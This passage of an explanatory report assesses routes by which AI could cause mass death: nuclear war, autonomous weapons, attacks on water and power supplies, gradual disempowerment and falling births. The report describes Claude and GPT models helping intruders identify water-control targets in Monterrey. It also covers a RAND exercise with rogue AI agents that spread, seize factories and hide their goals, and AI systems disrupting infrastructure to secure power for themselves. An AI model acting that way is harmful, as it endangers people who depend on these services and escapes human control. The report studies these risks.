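| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | about 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | about 5.3 billion |

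The last row uses slightly more warheads than the 4,012 that SIPRI counts as deployed with missiles and aircraft today.

Scientists disagree mostly about how much soot would rise above the rain clouds. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, simulated the fires from the smallest of these wars and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, so the climate barely changed. Robock and colleagues objected that the group had simulated an area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire too early. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the effect on climate depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains. Real fires support both sides. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, and the global cooling that some scientists had feared never came. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose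 far above the rain clouds as the sun heated it. The famine figures also depend on how people respond. Continuing to trade, or feeding grain to people instead of livestock, would save many lives, but a war that destroyed ports and governments would make both harder.

Even if the sceptics are right about the soot, any of these wars would cause mass death, because the direct deaths alone would number in the tens or hundreds of millions. If the sceptics are wrong, the total could reach billions. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors rather than cause extinction.

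Nobody knows how likely such a war is, so nobody can say how much AI adds to the danger, but even a small increase would matter. If the yearly chance of war were one in 200 and AI raised it by a tenth, the extra risk would be one in 2,000 a year, or about 2 percent over four decades.

### Killing without willing killers

After a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely flown drone is not autonomous if its pilot chooses the target and decides to attack, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

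Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that cheap autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A million of them might need only a small staff, whereas an army of a million soldiers needs a million people who will follow orders, plus others to feed and command them. A ruler with such weapons could order a massacre that soldiers would refuse to carry out.

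History gives this argument limited support, because rulers have usually found enough people to do the killing. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish town, and offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted at once and more dropped out during the day, but the battalion still shot some 1,500 people. In the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the perpetrators killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part, or roughly one for every two or three victims if half a million died.

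But refusal has sometimes worked, especially when it came from people the government could not replace. Bulgarian politicians and church leaders stopped the deportation of about 48,000 Jews from the country's core territory in 1943. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons would threaten this kind of protection most, but would matter less to a government that already has plenty of volunteers.

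Governments also have older ways to kill many people with few participants. About 3,000 American airmen dropped the bombs that killed some 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945, and a crew of twelve dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Compared with such bombing, autonomous weapons would mainly make killing more selective. A government could try to kill one group while sparing its neighbours and leaving buildings intact.

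A government planning mass killing would first have to find its victims. In Rwanda, the killers used identity cards that stated the holder's ethnicity, and neighbours who knew who lived where. AI can search phone records, camera footage and official registers to compile a list of victims, and this may contribute more to state killing than autonomous weapons do. A ruler with such a list could have ordinary police do the killing, with AI replacing only the informers and clerks.

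### What holds such weapons back

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how deadly mass-produced small drones can be. Ukraine said it made more than two million in 2024. Most estimates of the soldiers killed on both sides by all weapons, from the 2022 invasion to the end of 2024, are in the low hundreds of thousands. So millions of drones have not caused millions of deaths. Many drones miss, break down or lose their signal to jamming, and soldiers hide, put up nets and shoot back.

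Civilians would have fewer defences, so the comparison understates the danger to them. Defenders also could not stop autonomous drones by jamming the link to a pilot, which is one of their best methods against piloted drones. But small drones have short ranges. Somebody has to bring them close to their targets, charge them, maintain them and replace the ones that are lost. To kill across a whole country, a government would have to do this in thousands of places. The simplest drones sell for hundreds of dollars, so cost would not stop a large state, but it would be a serious obstacle for a small group. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has nevertheless warned that weapons of this kind could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations.

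Autonomous killing would still need many workers to run its supply chain. Unlike the policemen at Józefów, a technician who charges batteries in a warehouse may never see a victim or even know what the work is for, and so has less occasion to refuse. People outside could still attack the factories, depots and power supply, so cutting the electricity would do more against a long campaign of drone attacks than against a nuclear launch, although the government that ordered the killing would be guarding the power stations.

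### Choosing targets today, and the talks in Geneva

Armies already use AI to find targets, but people usually decide whether to strike. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. The best-known case is Israel's use of Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza. Journalists found that these systems helped produce lists of people and places to attack. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes such systems, which support the choice of targets, from weapons that attack by themselves.

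The difference can be small in practice. In 2024 the news site +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target. If the report is right, one officer working at that pace could review the entire list in about 26 eight-hour days. The strikes still required pilots, bombs and ground crews, so AI saved more labour in choosing targets than in attacking them. In other wars, the public often cannot tell how much a human was involved in a given attack. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and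 the Middle East.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and limiting all others. Governments disagree about which weapons belong in each group. They also disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon, which would determine how much a treaty covers. India, Japan and Singapore, for example, want the definition to include only weapons that identify a target as well as select and attack it, partly to exclude guided missiles.

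In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements that a future agreement could contain. Campaigners hoped this would lead to negotiations within a year, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged before the review conference that November. About 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and one objection can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working until 2028, without settling whether any rules would be binding. States that lose patience could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did over landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the largest military powers could stay out of it.

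Even a strong treaty under this convention might not cover what worries Russell most, a government using autonomous weapons against its own population. The Geneva talks focus on the laws of war, which govern armed conflict, but a government might carry out such attacks in peacetime and call them policing. A separate UN meeting in New York in May 2025 had no power to negotiate rules, but Bruun and colleagues note that many states welcomed it because they could discuss such domestic uses there.

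## Attacks on power, water and food supplies

An attack on an electricity grid kills more slowly than drones or bombs, by stopping the machines that supply clean water, heat, medicine and food. Attackers could do much of this by hacking, without a laboratory or an army, and AI agents are already good at hacking. Whether such an attack could cause mass death depends mainly on how long the power stays off and over how large an area.

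### How a long blackout kills

| Time without power | What fails | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Traffic lights, lifts and trains; most petrol pumps; water pressure in tall buildings; medical equipment in homes; fridges, after about four hours | People on home ventilators or oxygen |
| Days | Phone masts; stored water; sewage pumps; freezers; some hospital generators; homes become dangerously cold or hot | Old people, babies, dialysis patients |
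| Weeks | Diesel for generators; chemicals for treating water; supplies of medicines such as insulin; food deliveries to cities | Almost everyone |

These failures make each other worse. A hospital can run on a diesel generator, but fuel depots need electricity to pump diesel into tankers. Raised tanks can keep water flowing for perhaps a day. Once the pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes, and many people can't boil their tap water without power. Most gas boilers need electricity for their pumps and controls. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts stopped equipment at gas wells and pipelines, which left gas-fired power stations short of fuel and prolonged the blackout.

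Some people die while trying to cope without power. They run a generator or a charcoal grill indoors and breathe carbon monoxide, or they knock over a candle and start a fire.

### Deaths in real blackouts

Governments usually count the deaths that a doctor or coroner blamed on the event. This count can miss a heart patient who died because the ambulance came late. Statisticians also compare all deaths in the period with the number they would expect in normal times. The difference, called excess deaths, is usually larger than the official count and less certain.

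| Blackout | People affected | Deaths officials or news reports attributed to it | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2021 | More than 10 million, for up to about four days | 246 | About 700 (426 to 978) |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | All 3.3 million, many of them for months | 64 at first | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | More than 50 million, for less than a day | About 8 | No settled estimate |

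The Texas and Puerto Rico figures include deaths from the storms themselves. In Texas, exposure to cold caused about two thirds of the deaths in the official count. The higher estimate is from an analysis by BuzzFeed News. Puerto Rico's government kept its count at 64 for most of a year before adopting an estimate of 2,975 by researchers at George Washington University. An earlier survey led by Harvard researchers estimated 4,645 deaths, with a range of 793 to 8,498 because it reached only 3,299 households. Relatives in that survey blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

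The Iberian blackout affected far more people but ended quickly, in mild weather. About 1,500 people die in Spain and Portugal on an ordinary day, so a few dozen extra deaths would be hard to detect. Short blackouts can kill more people than officials notice. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City, where officials had counted only a handful.

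About 0.09 percent of Puerto Rico's population died, which would be about 300,000 people in today's United States. The toll was worse in Iraq in 1991, when American-led bombing knocked out most of the country's electricity and, with it, water pumping and sewage treatment. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated that the war's effects on health killed about 111,000 Iraqis that year, or roughly 0.6 percent of the population. The blackout didn't cause all of these deaths, since sanctions, uprisings and the flight of refugees contributed. But the same share of Americans would be about two million people, which would count as mass death.

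### The claim that most Americans would die

Many people repeat a much higher figure, that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year if the national grid collapsed. It goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing about electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, had read William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, then unpublished, in which such an attack kills 90 percent of the population in a year. He asked William Graham, who chaired the official commission on the subject, whether this was realistic. Graham thought it was in the correct range, reasoning that a mostly rural economy might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and others later repeated similar figures to Congress, often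 without mentioning the novel.

Nobody derived the number from a model of how people would die. The land could feed many more people than Graham's 30 million, which is close to the American population of 1860. In 1930 the country had 123 million people, and only about one farm in ten had mains electricity, though farms then had horses and hand pumps, which most modern farms lack. American farmers now harvest roughly 400 million tonnes of maize a year, mostly for animals and fuel. About a fifth of one harvest contains enough calories to feed the whole country for a year. The difficulty would be getting the maize from the Midwest to the cities without fuel, payments or working phones.

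The claim also depends on the whole grid failing, staying down for a year and getting little outside help. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, concluded in 2019 that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out a region of several states but probably not the whole country. Supporters of the commission objected that the institute had understated the damage. They have a good argument about repairs, since a large transformer can take years to replace and a country would struggle to replace hundreds at once. Texas and Puerto Rico also got help from places that still had power, so the measured deaths don't set an upper limit for a national collapse, but they don't support the 90 percent figure either.

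Cyberattacks usually leave most equipment intact, which makes a year-long national blackout harder to cause. Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?*, an alarmist blog post, describes second-hand a GovAI scenario in which a cyberattack cuts power to 100 million Americans for a week. The blackout in the scenario is not nationwide because the American system is divided into large regions. The Texas blackout led to roughly 70 excess deaths per million people who lost power. At that rate, the GovAI scenario would kill about 7,000 people. A week without power could be far deadlier than the few days in Texas, but even ten times as many deaths would be well short of a million.

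### What attackers have done with AI

By early December 2026, hackers using AI had broken into many organisations, but no public report had linked them to a large blackout.

The best-documented attempt to attack a utility with AI took place in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. Intruders who had entered the office network of the city's water and drainage company used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack*, the intruders seemed to have no experience of attacking industrial equipment. Claude identified one system as linked to the water controls and a potentially important target. The intruders tried to get into the controls and failed. Dragos, the security firm that investigated, found that AI had sped up known techniques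 but not invented new ones, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

The fact that Claude recognized the target may matter more than the failure of the attempt. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sabotage has stayed rare because few hackers understand the machinery they gain access to. One intruder who did understand it destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer. The makers of a program aimed at Israeli water plants left its central function unfinished, and a mistake in its code made it delete itself. If AI can explain an unfamiliar plant to an attacker, it will weaken this protection, much as expert advice could weaken one of the barriers to biological weapons.

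In late July 2026, hackers attacked water systems across the United States. Officials suspected a link to Iran, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Some towns lost pressure and told residents to boil their water. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that American officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a type of control device that had played a key role in the attacks. Around the time of the first water attacks, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power generator for four days, without noticeably affecting national supply (Help Net Security, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026).

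In October, hackers made fridges and freezers heat up in about 700 French supermarkets. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that a shop manager in Normandy threw out all the fresh food, although the equipment was working again later that day. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that there is no confirmed evidence that AI was involved.

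On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had broken into organisations' systems or made services unavailable. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, but could find in minutes what might have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said basic security still works, but its annual report judged that AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure were likely by 2028. An attempted attack on Poland's grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blame on Russia, shows how much harm such attacks could do. It could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

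The FBI then warned on 5 December that hackers were using AI for several stages of an intrusion, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the campaigns had been under way since at least October and had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. In an earlier advisory, the FBI said one AI tool could cut the time from choosing a target to gaining high-level access to under three hours. That advisory listed energy and health among the sectors attacked since August, according to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. Neither warning described a blackout, and hackers can target an energy company without reaching the controls of a power station.

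Defenders can also cause failures when they hurry. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes the November outages that hit banks, Microsoft services and American air traffic control to organisations rushing out security updates to stay ahead of attackers, though many people blamed AI attacks.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how American officials might respond to something much larger. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest mostly analysts. In each two-hour run, a different group played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president.

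In the story, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, investigators established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried them out. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal their goals.

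The players could not determine who had attacked, and their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They did not think the United States could do both. They also doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a broad scale, and did not know which to shut down first. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

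Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. But Smith and colleagues had written the agents' worldwide spread into the story, so the players' view is weak evidence of how likely such a spread is. The confusion over who had attacked is more informative, because it arose before the players knew that any AI was involved. Such confusion could also follow an ordinary cyberattack.

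### An attacker that needs the grid

An AI system that brought down the grid would also cut off its own chips once the data centres' backup power ran out. A rogue AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to spare the grid, at least where it was running. It might try to control the supply instead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, mentions the possibility that AI systems could disrupt infrastructure to secure more power for themselves. People who lost electricity to such an AI could still die, but the AI would have to keep power stations and fuel supplies working, and today that means keeping the people who run them alive.

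Human attackers don't have this reason to hold back. A state can run its AI at home while it attacks another country's grid, and a group that wants society to collapse may not care if its AI stops too. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks one purpose of the July attacks was to show that Iran could cut off water to American data centres, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

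A reckless agent might not consider its own power supply. Suppose someone tells an agent to disrupt as many industrial systems as it can, and one of them is the power station that supplies its servers. The agent would shut down, but only after doing the damage. Losing power would at least stop it from interfering with repairs, unless copies were running elsewhere. Jackson expects harmful accidents involving AI agents to become a regular occurrence, because small faults in closely connected systems can combine in unforeseen ways.

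### Working by hand

When hackers stopped a pump in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the crew took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours, while residents drew on a storage tank. The estimates of deaths on a national scale assume that thousands of crews would fail to restore service for months.

Ukraine's grid has faced a harder test, because Russia has bombed its power stations and substations since 2022, which does far more physical damage than most cyberattacks. On one day in early November 2026, Russian forces struck energy facilities more than 20 times and caused emergency blackouts in several regions, including Kyiv. Thousands of workers were repairing the damage around the clock and restoring power to essential services first, according to UA.News' *Today, the Russians carried out the largest-scale attack on the energy sector* (2026). Ukrainians have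 suffered badly from these attacks, but the grid has not collapsed permanently. Ukraine has had years of practice, and it imports electricity and spare parts from its neighbours.

The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, which makes it hard to disable them all. But many use the same control devices, so one weakness can expose many systems at once. Some operators avoid the problem by keeping their controls off the internet. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that keeping connected equipment secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

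Staff can take manual control only if the equipment still allows it and they know how. A utility that replaces its night shift with software saves money, but may discover only in an emergency that it no longer has the staff to run its equipment by hand. The players in RAND's exercise wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care, as well as emergency communications, all of which governments or companies would have to pay for in advance. American regulators have found it hard to impose even basic measures. Sabin recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency tried during the Biden administration to make water utilities adopt minimum cybersecurity standards, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

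## Slow population decline, and competition for energy and land

Pandemics, wars and blackouts kill people, but a population can also shrink because fewer people are born. Some people expect AI to shrink the population by reducing births, whether or not anyone plans it. That is not mass death, because nobody has to die early, but people often confuse the two in rumours and headlines.

### The depopulation rumour

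The theory that a secret elite plans to get rid of most of humanity is older than today's AI. Conspiracy Watch's *Depopulation* lists Lyndon LaRouche and Alex Jones among the theory's promoters, and LaRouche was already campaigning on the idea in the early 1980s.

In March 2024, a version about AI spread on social media. Posts claimed that Klaus Schwab, then the head of the World Economic Forum, had said that people who refused AI would become extinct. Stiller (2024), in *No, Klaus Schwab Did Not Say Humans Who ‘Refuse’ Artificial Intelligence Would ‘Become Extinct’*, traced the claim to The People's Voice, a website that has repeatedly published false stories. Africa Check (2024) reviewed the 14-minute speech behind the story and found no such statement. The closest Schwab came was to say that robotics and AI would put human well-being first and that everyone should share the benefits.

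That August an Instagram post claimed that a Forum document "confirms 6 billion humans will die in 2025", but the world's population grew that year. Czopek (2024), in *No evidence of a World Economic Forum document*, traced the claim to a headline on a misinformation site. The article relied on another website, which describes its sources as "Internet gurus" and "unsigned reports".

Other versions distort something real. *No, Bill Gates did not outline 2018 plan to depopulate the planet* (Valverde, 2018) checked a story that presented the Gates Foundation's vaccine work as proof of a plan to kill people. Demographers have long observed that parents tend to have fewer children once they can expect their children to survive, so vaccines can slow population growth while saving lives. AAP FactCheck's *Conspiracies swirl around UN population talks* looked at a claim that world leaders agreed at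 a 1994 conference to cut the population to 800 million by 2030, but the conference set no population target.

These checks found no plan, order or budget. They can't prove that no secret plan exists, but they show that some of the best-known evidence for one is invented or distorted. Some governments have forced births down. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure, and China punished couples for having a second child until 2015. That history may make the rumours easier to believe, but both governments announced their policies, and neither was trying to kill its population.

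Serious researchers do share one idea with the rumour, that powerful people will have less use for everyone else once machines do the work. This would matter even if nobody were plotting anything.

### A world of 100 million

The best-known forecast of a population collapse caused by AI comes from Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University. NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025) reports his reasoning that AI will replace most work and that people will not want children destined to be unemployed. Yardbarker, an American entertainment and sports site, traces the forecast to an interview with The Sun.

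Kak's wording was more careful than the headlines. He credited the figure to unnamed "demographers", said the population "could" fall "as low as" 100 million, and gave the date as 2300 or 2380. He also said, "I'm not saying that these trends will continue".

A simple formula shows what the forecast would require. Fertility is the average number of children a woman has in her lifetime. In countries where few children die, about 2.1 keeps the population steady. If a generation lasts 30 years, the population after a given number of years is roughly

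N = N₀ × (fertility / 2.1)^(years / 30)

where N₀ is the population at the start. Starting from 8.2 billion in 2026, the formula gives these results.

| Average world fertility from now on | Population in 2200 | Population in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 1.8 | 3.4 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.2 billion | 380 million |
| 1.3 | 510 million | 100 million |

So for the population to fall to Kak's number, world fertility would have to average about 1.3, starting immediately and lasting 274 years, or about 1.45 if the date is 2380. Fertility that low is possible, since China's is now around 1.0 and South Korea's is lower. But the world average was still 2.2 in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026).

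The formula also exaggerates the speed of the fall because it leaves out longer lives and the many young people who have yet to have children. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, 2013) models a world whose fertility gradually settles near 1.5 children per woman. It projects 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200, roughly two to two and a half times as many as the formula gives.

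Professional population projections for this century fall far short of a collapse. The United Nations' 2024 projection, as summarised by the Canadian research institute IISD, has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. In the UN's low-birth scenario, cited by Wood Mackenzie, it peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

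The UN's population projections may be too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility has probably dropped below replacement in 2026 for the first time in history. The worldwide replacement level is slightly above 2.1 births per woman because more children die in poor countries. They expect the world's population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report.

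Beyond 2100, small differences in fertility lead to very large differences in population. An older UN projection described in Inter-American Dialogue's *World Population to 2300* gave 2.3 billion people in 2300 if women had on average a quarter of a child fewer than two, and 36.4 billion if they had a quarter of a child more than two. A later study, covered in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, assumed that world fertility would not fall below 1.2 or stay at that level for long. The study calculated that a lasting rate of 1.2 would cut the population by 98 percent in two centuries, and considered it plausible that people would act well before then. They might, but South Korea has spent more than 200 billion dollars trying to raise its birth rate, with little success.

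### Whether AI lowers births

AI did not start the decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), studied 236 countries and territories since 1950. The part of the trend common to all of them peaked in 1978. Since then the fall has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, who are not the heaviest users of chatbots. They find that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, and conjecture that modern life has made it harder to have a third child and easier to have no children.

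AI could still reduce births further, and the way with the best evidence is job loss. To isolate its effect, economists study factory and office closures, which workers don't choose. Simply comparing employed and unemployed people would prove little, because someone who plans a family may choose a different job, and poor health can reduce both work and births. Emilia Del Bono, Andrea Weber and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found that Austrian women who lost their jobs in closures had 5 to 10 percent fewer children over the next few years. In Finland, Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu found about three fewer births for every 100 women who lost their jobs, and no clear effect when men lost theirs.

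Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella studied American regions where factories installed many industrial robots. Marriages and births to married couples fell there, but births outside marriage rose, and the overall birth rate did not change.

These effects are far too small to produce the decline Kak forecasts. If every woman in the world had 10 percent fewer children, fertility would drop from 2.2 to about 2.0 children per woman, whereas reaching 1.3 would take a fall of roughly 40 percent. But the people in these studies could look for other work, and permanent mass unemployment might frighten people out of having children much more than one closure does. If governments replaced the lost income, people might instead have more children, because parents would have more time.

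There is much less evidence about AI companions, the chatbots people use as friends or romantic partners. They have been popular for only a few years, too short a time to see how many children their users will have. If surveys find that users are more often single, that could mean that companions keep people from dating, or that single people seek out companions. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea faced a similar problem when they studied whether Brazilian soap operas, which featured many small families, affected birth rates. The network that broadcast them reached different areas in different years, so the economists could compare those areas, and they found that births fell slightly where the network had arrived. Companion apps become available in nearly every country at once, so that method will be harder to repeat.

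### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their own societies without any AI attacking them or plotting to. They think economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because companies and states can't function without people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of the economy, and household spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many people fed and reasonably willing to cooperate.

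AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would remove this protection in stages. Companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave employers even more reliant on machines. As wages fell, people would spend less, and businesses would turn to whoever still had money. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, or to fear them if its police and soldiers were automated.

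The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend entirely on a government that no longer needed them.

They compare such governments to oil states, which can pay their bills without taxing citizens much. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but in Equatorial Guinea oil made the ruling family rich while most people stayed poor. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so the institutions a country has when the AI money arrives may matter a great deal.

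Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and shelter even though the economy looks rich by standard measures. Only the second would cause mass death, and the paper gives less detail about how a society would move from the first to the second.

Critics have disputed several steps of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of companies and land, who are people. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax away more than half of it. The notes also ask how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI did what they wanted and told them the truth. These people would see the danger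 coming, and they are few enough to make a deal.

This is a good argument that humans won't all lose power, but it's much less reassuring for most people. The poorest half of humanity owns only about 2 percent of the world's wealth, so it would have almost no income from capital. Power could also become extremely concentrated, as the notes acknowledge. A guess in the notes puts the chance of this, or of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, at ten times the chance that AI that does what its developers intend will disempower all humans. If a tiny group controlled the economy and the army, the survival of billions could depend on its goodwill.

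The notes also suggest that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish any company or country that holds back. Climate change is some evidence for their view, since emissions kept rising for decades after governments understood the problem.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the paper treats people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects opposing political blocs to form and the European Union, China and the United States to take different approaches, so a single worldwide decline looks unlikely.

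The machine-breakers lost, but the writers won some protection because the studios still needed them. Resistance has a fair chance if it comes while employers and armies still need people, but it may not have one later. In Jedlička's account, the future could also be more violent than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because fear of losing out to AI could start serious conflicts before AI can replace everyone.

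### Outbid for food, land and power

Competition for resources is the most direct way for disempowerment to become deadly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while total production grows. This could happen without any AI intending to kill people, if landowners could earn more from data centres or solar farms than from growing wheat.

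People have starved before because they could not afford food. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending and hoarding helped drive the price of rice far above what farm labourers could pay, and two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but the people who died were overwhelmingly the rural poor.

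People can be outbid for a resource they depend on and still survive. Starting in the 1970s, growing cities bought most of the water rights in Crowley County, Colorado, and its irrigated land shrank from more than 50,000 acres to about a tenth of that. The local economy never recovered, but nobody starved, because the farmers were paid and the shops still had food from elsewhere. A worldwide AI economy would be more dangerous if it left people with nothing to sell and bid up prices everywhere at once.

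AI's demand for power would have to be far larger than today's before it took much of the world's cropland. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so one gigawatt of steady power takes about 100 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's cropland would supply roughly 15,000 gigawatts. That is nearly four times all the electricity the world now uses, and data centres of every kind use only a few percent of today's supply. Builders could also use deserts and rooftops first. Local shortages could come much sooner, particularly where a town and a data centre share a weak grid or a small river.

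Governments can reserve water and power for households, and often do in a drought or a fuel crisis. They could also put households ahead of AI companies, as long as voters had the power to insist on it. If people lost that political power, AI's demand for energy would be a reason for AI companies, or AI systems acting for themselves, to take what people need. The electricity reply treats that demand only as a weakness.

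### Waste heat

Even an AI economy with unlimited fuel would run into a physical limit, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat.

The world now uses about 664 exajoules of energy a year, based on Wood Mackenzie's forecast (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That is an average of about 21 trillion watts, or about 0.02 percent of the roughly 122,000 trillion watts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. The direct heating effect of human energy use is tiny next to that of greenhouse gases.

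After six doublings of energy use, the heat released would be 64 times greater, or about 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Spread over the planet's surface, that would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the total heating effect of human activity so far, including greenhouse gases. It would eventually warm the world by perhaps 2°C on top of any other warming. After three more doublings, the heat would equal about 9 percent of absorbed sunlight, and the planet would warm by around 6°C even before melting ice and extra water vapour added to the warming. Farming would fail in many places, and heat alone would kill people in the hottest regions. Computer chips often run at 70 or 80°C, so machines could keep working in air that would kill a person, though cooling them would cost more.

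The date depends on how fast energy use grows. At 2 percent a year, energy use doubles every 35 years, so the first six doublings take about 210 years. If self-building factories doubled it every five years, the first six doublings would take 30 years. Wood Mackenzie expects world energy use to peak in 2035 at only 8 percent above today's level, which is much slower growth than in either case.

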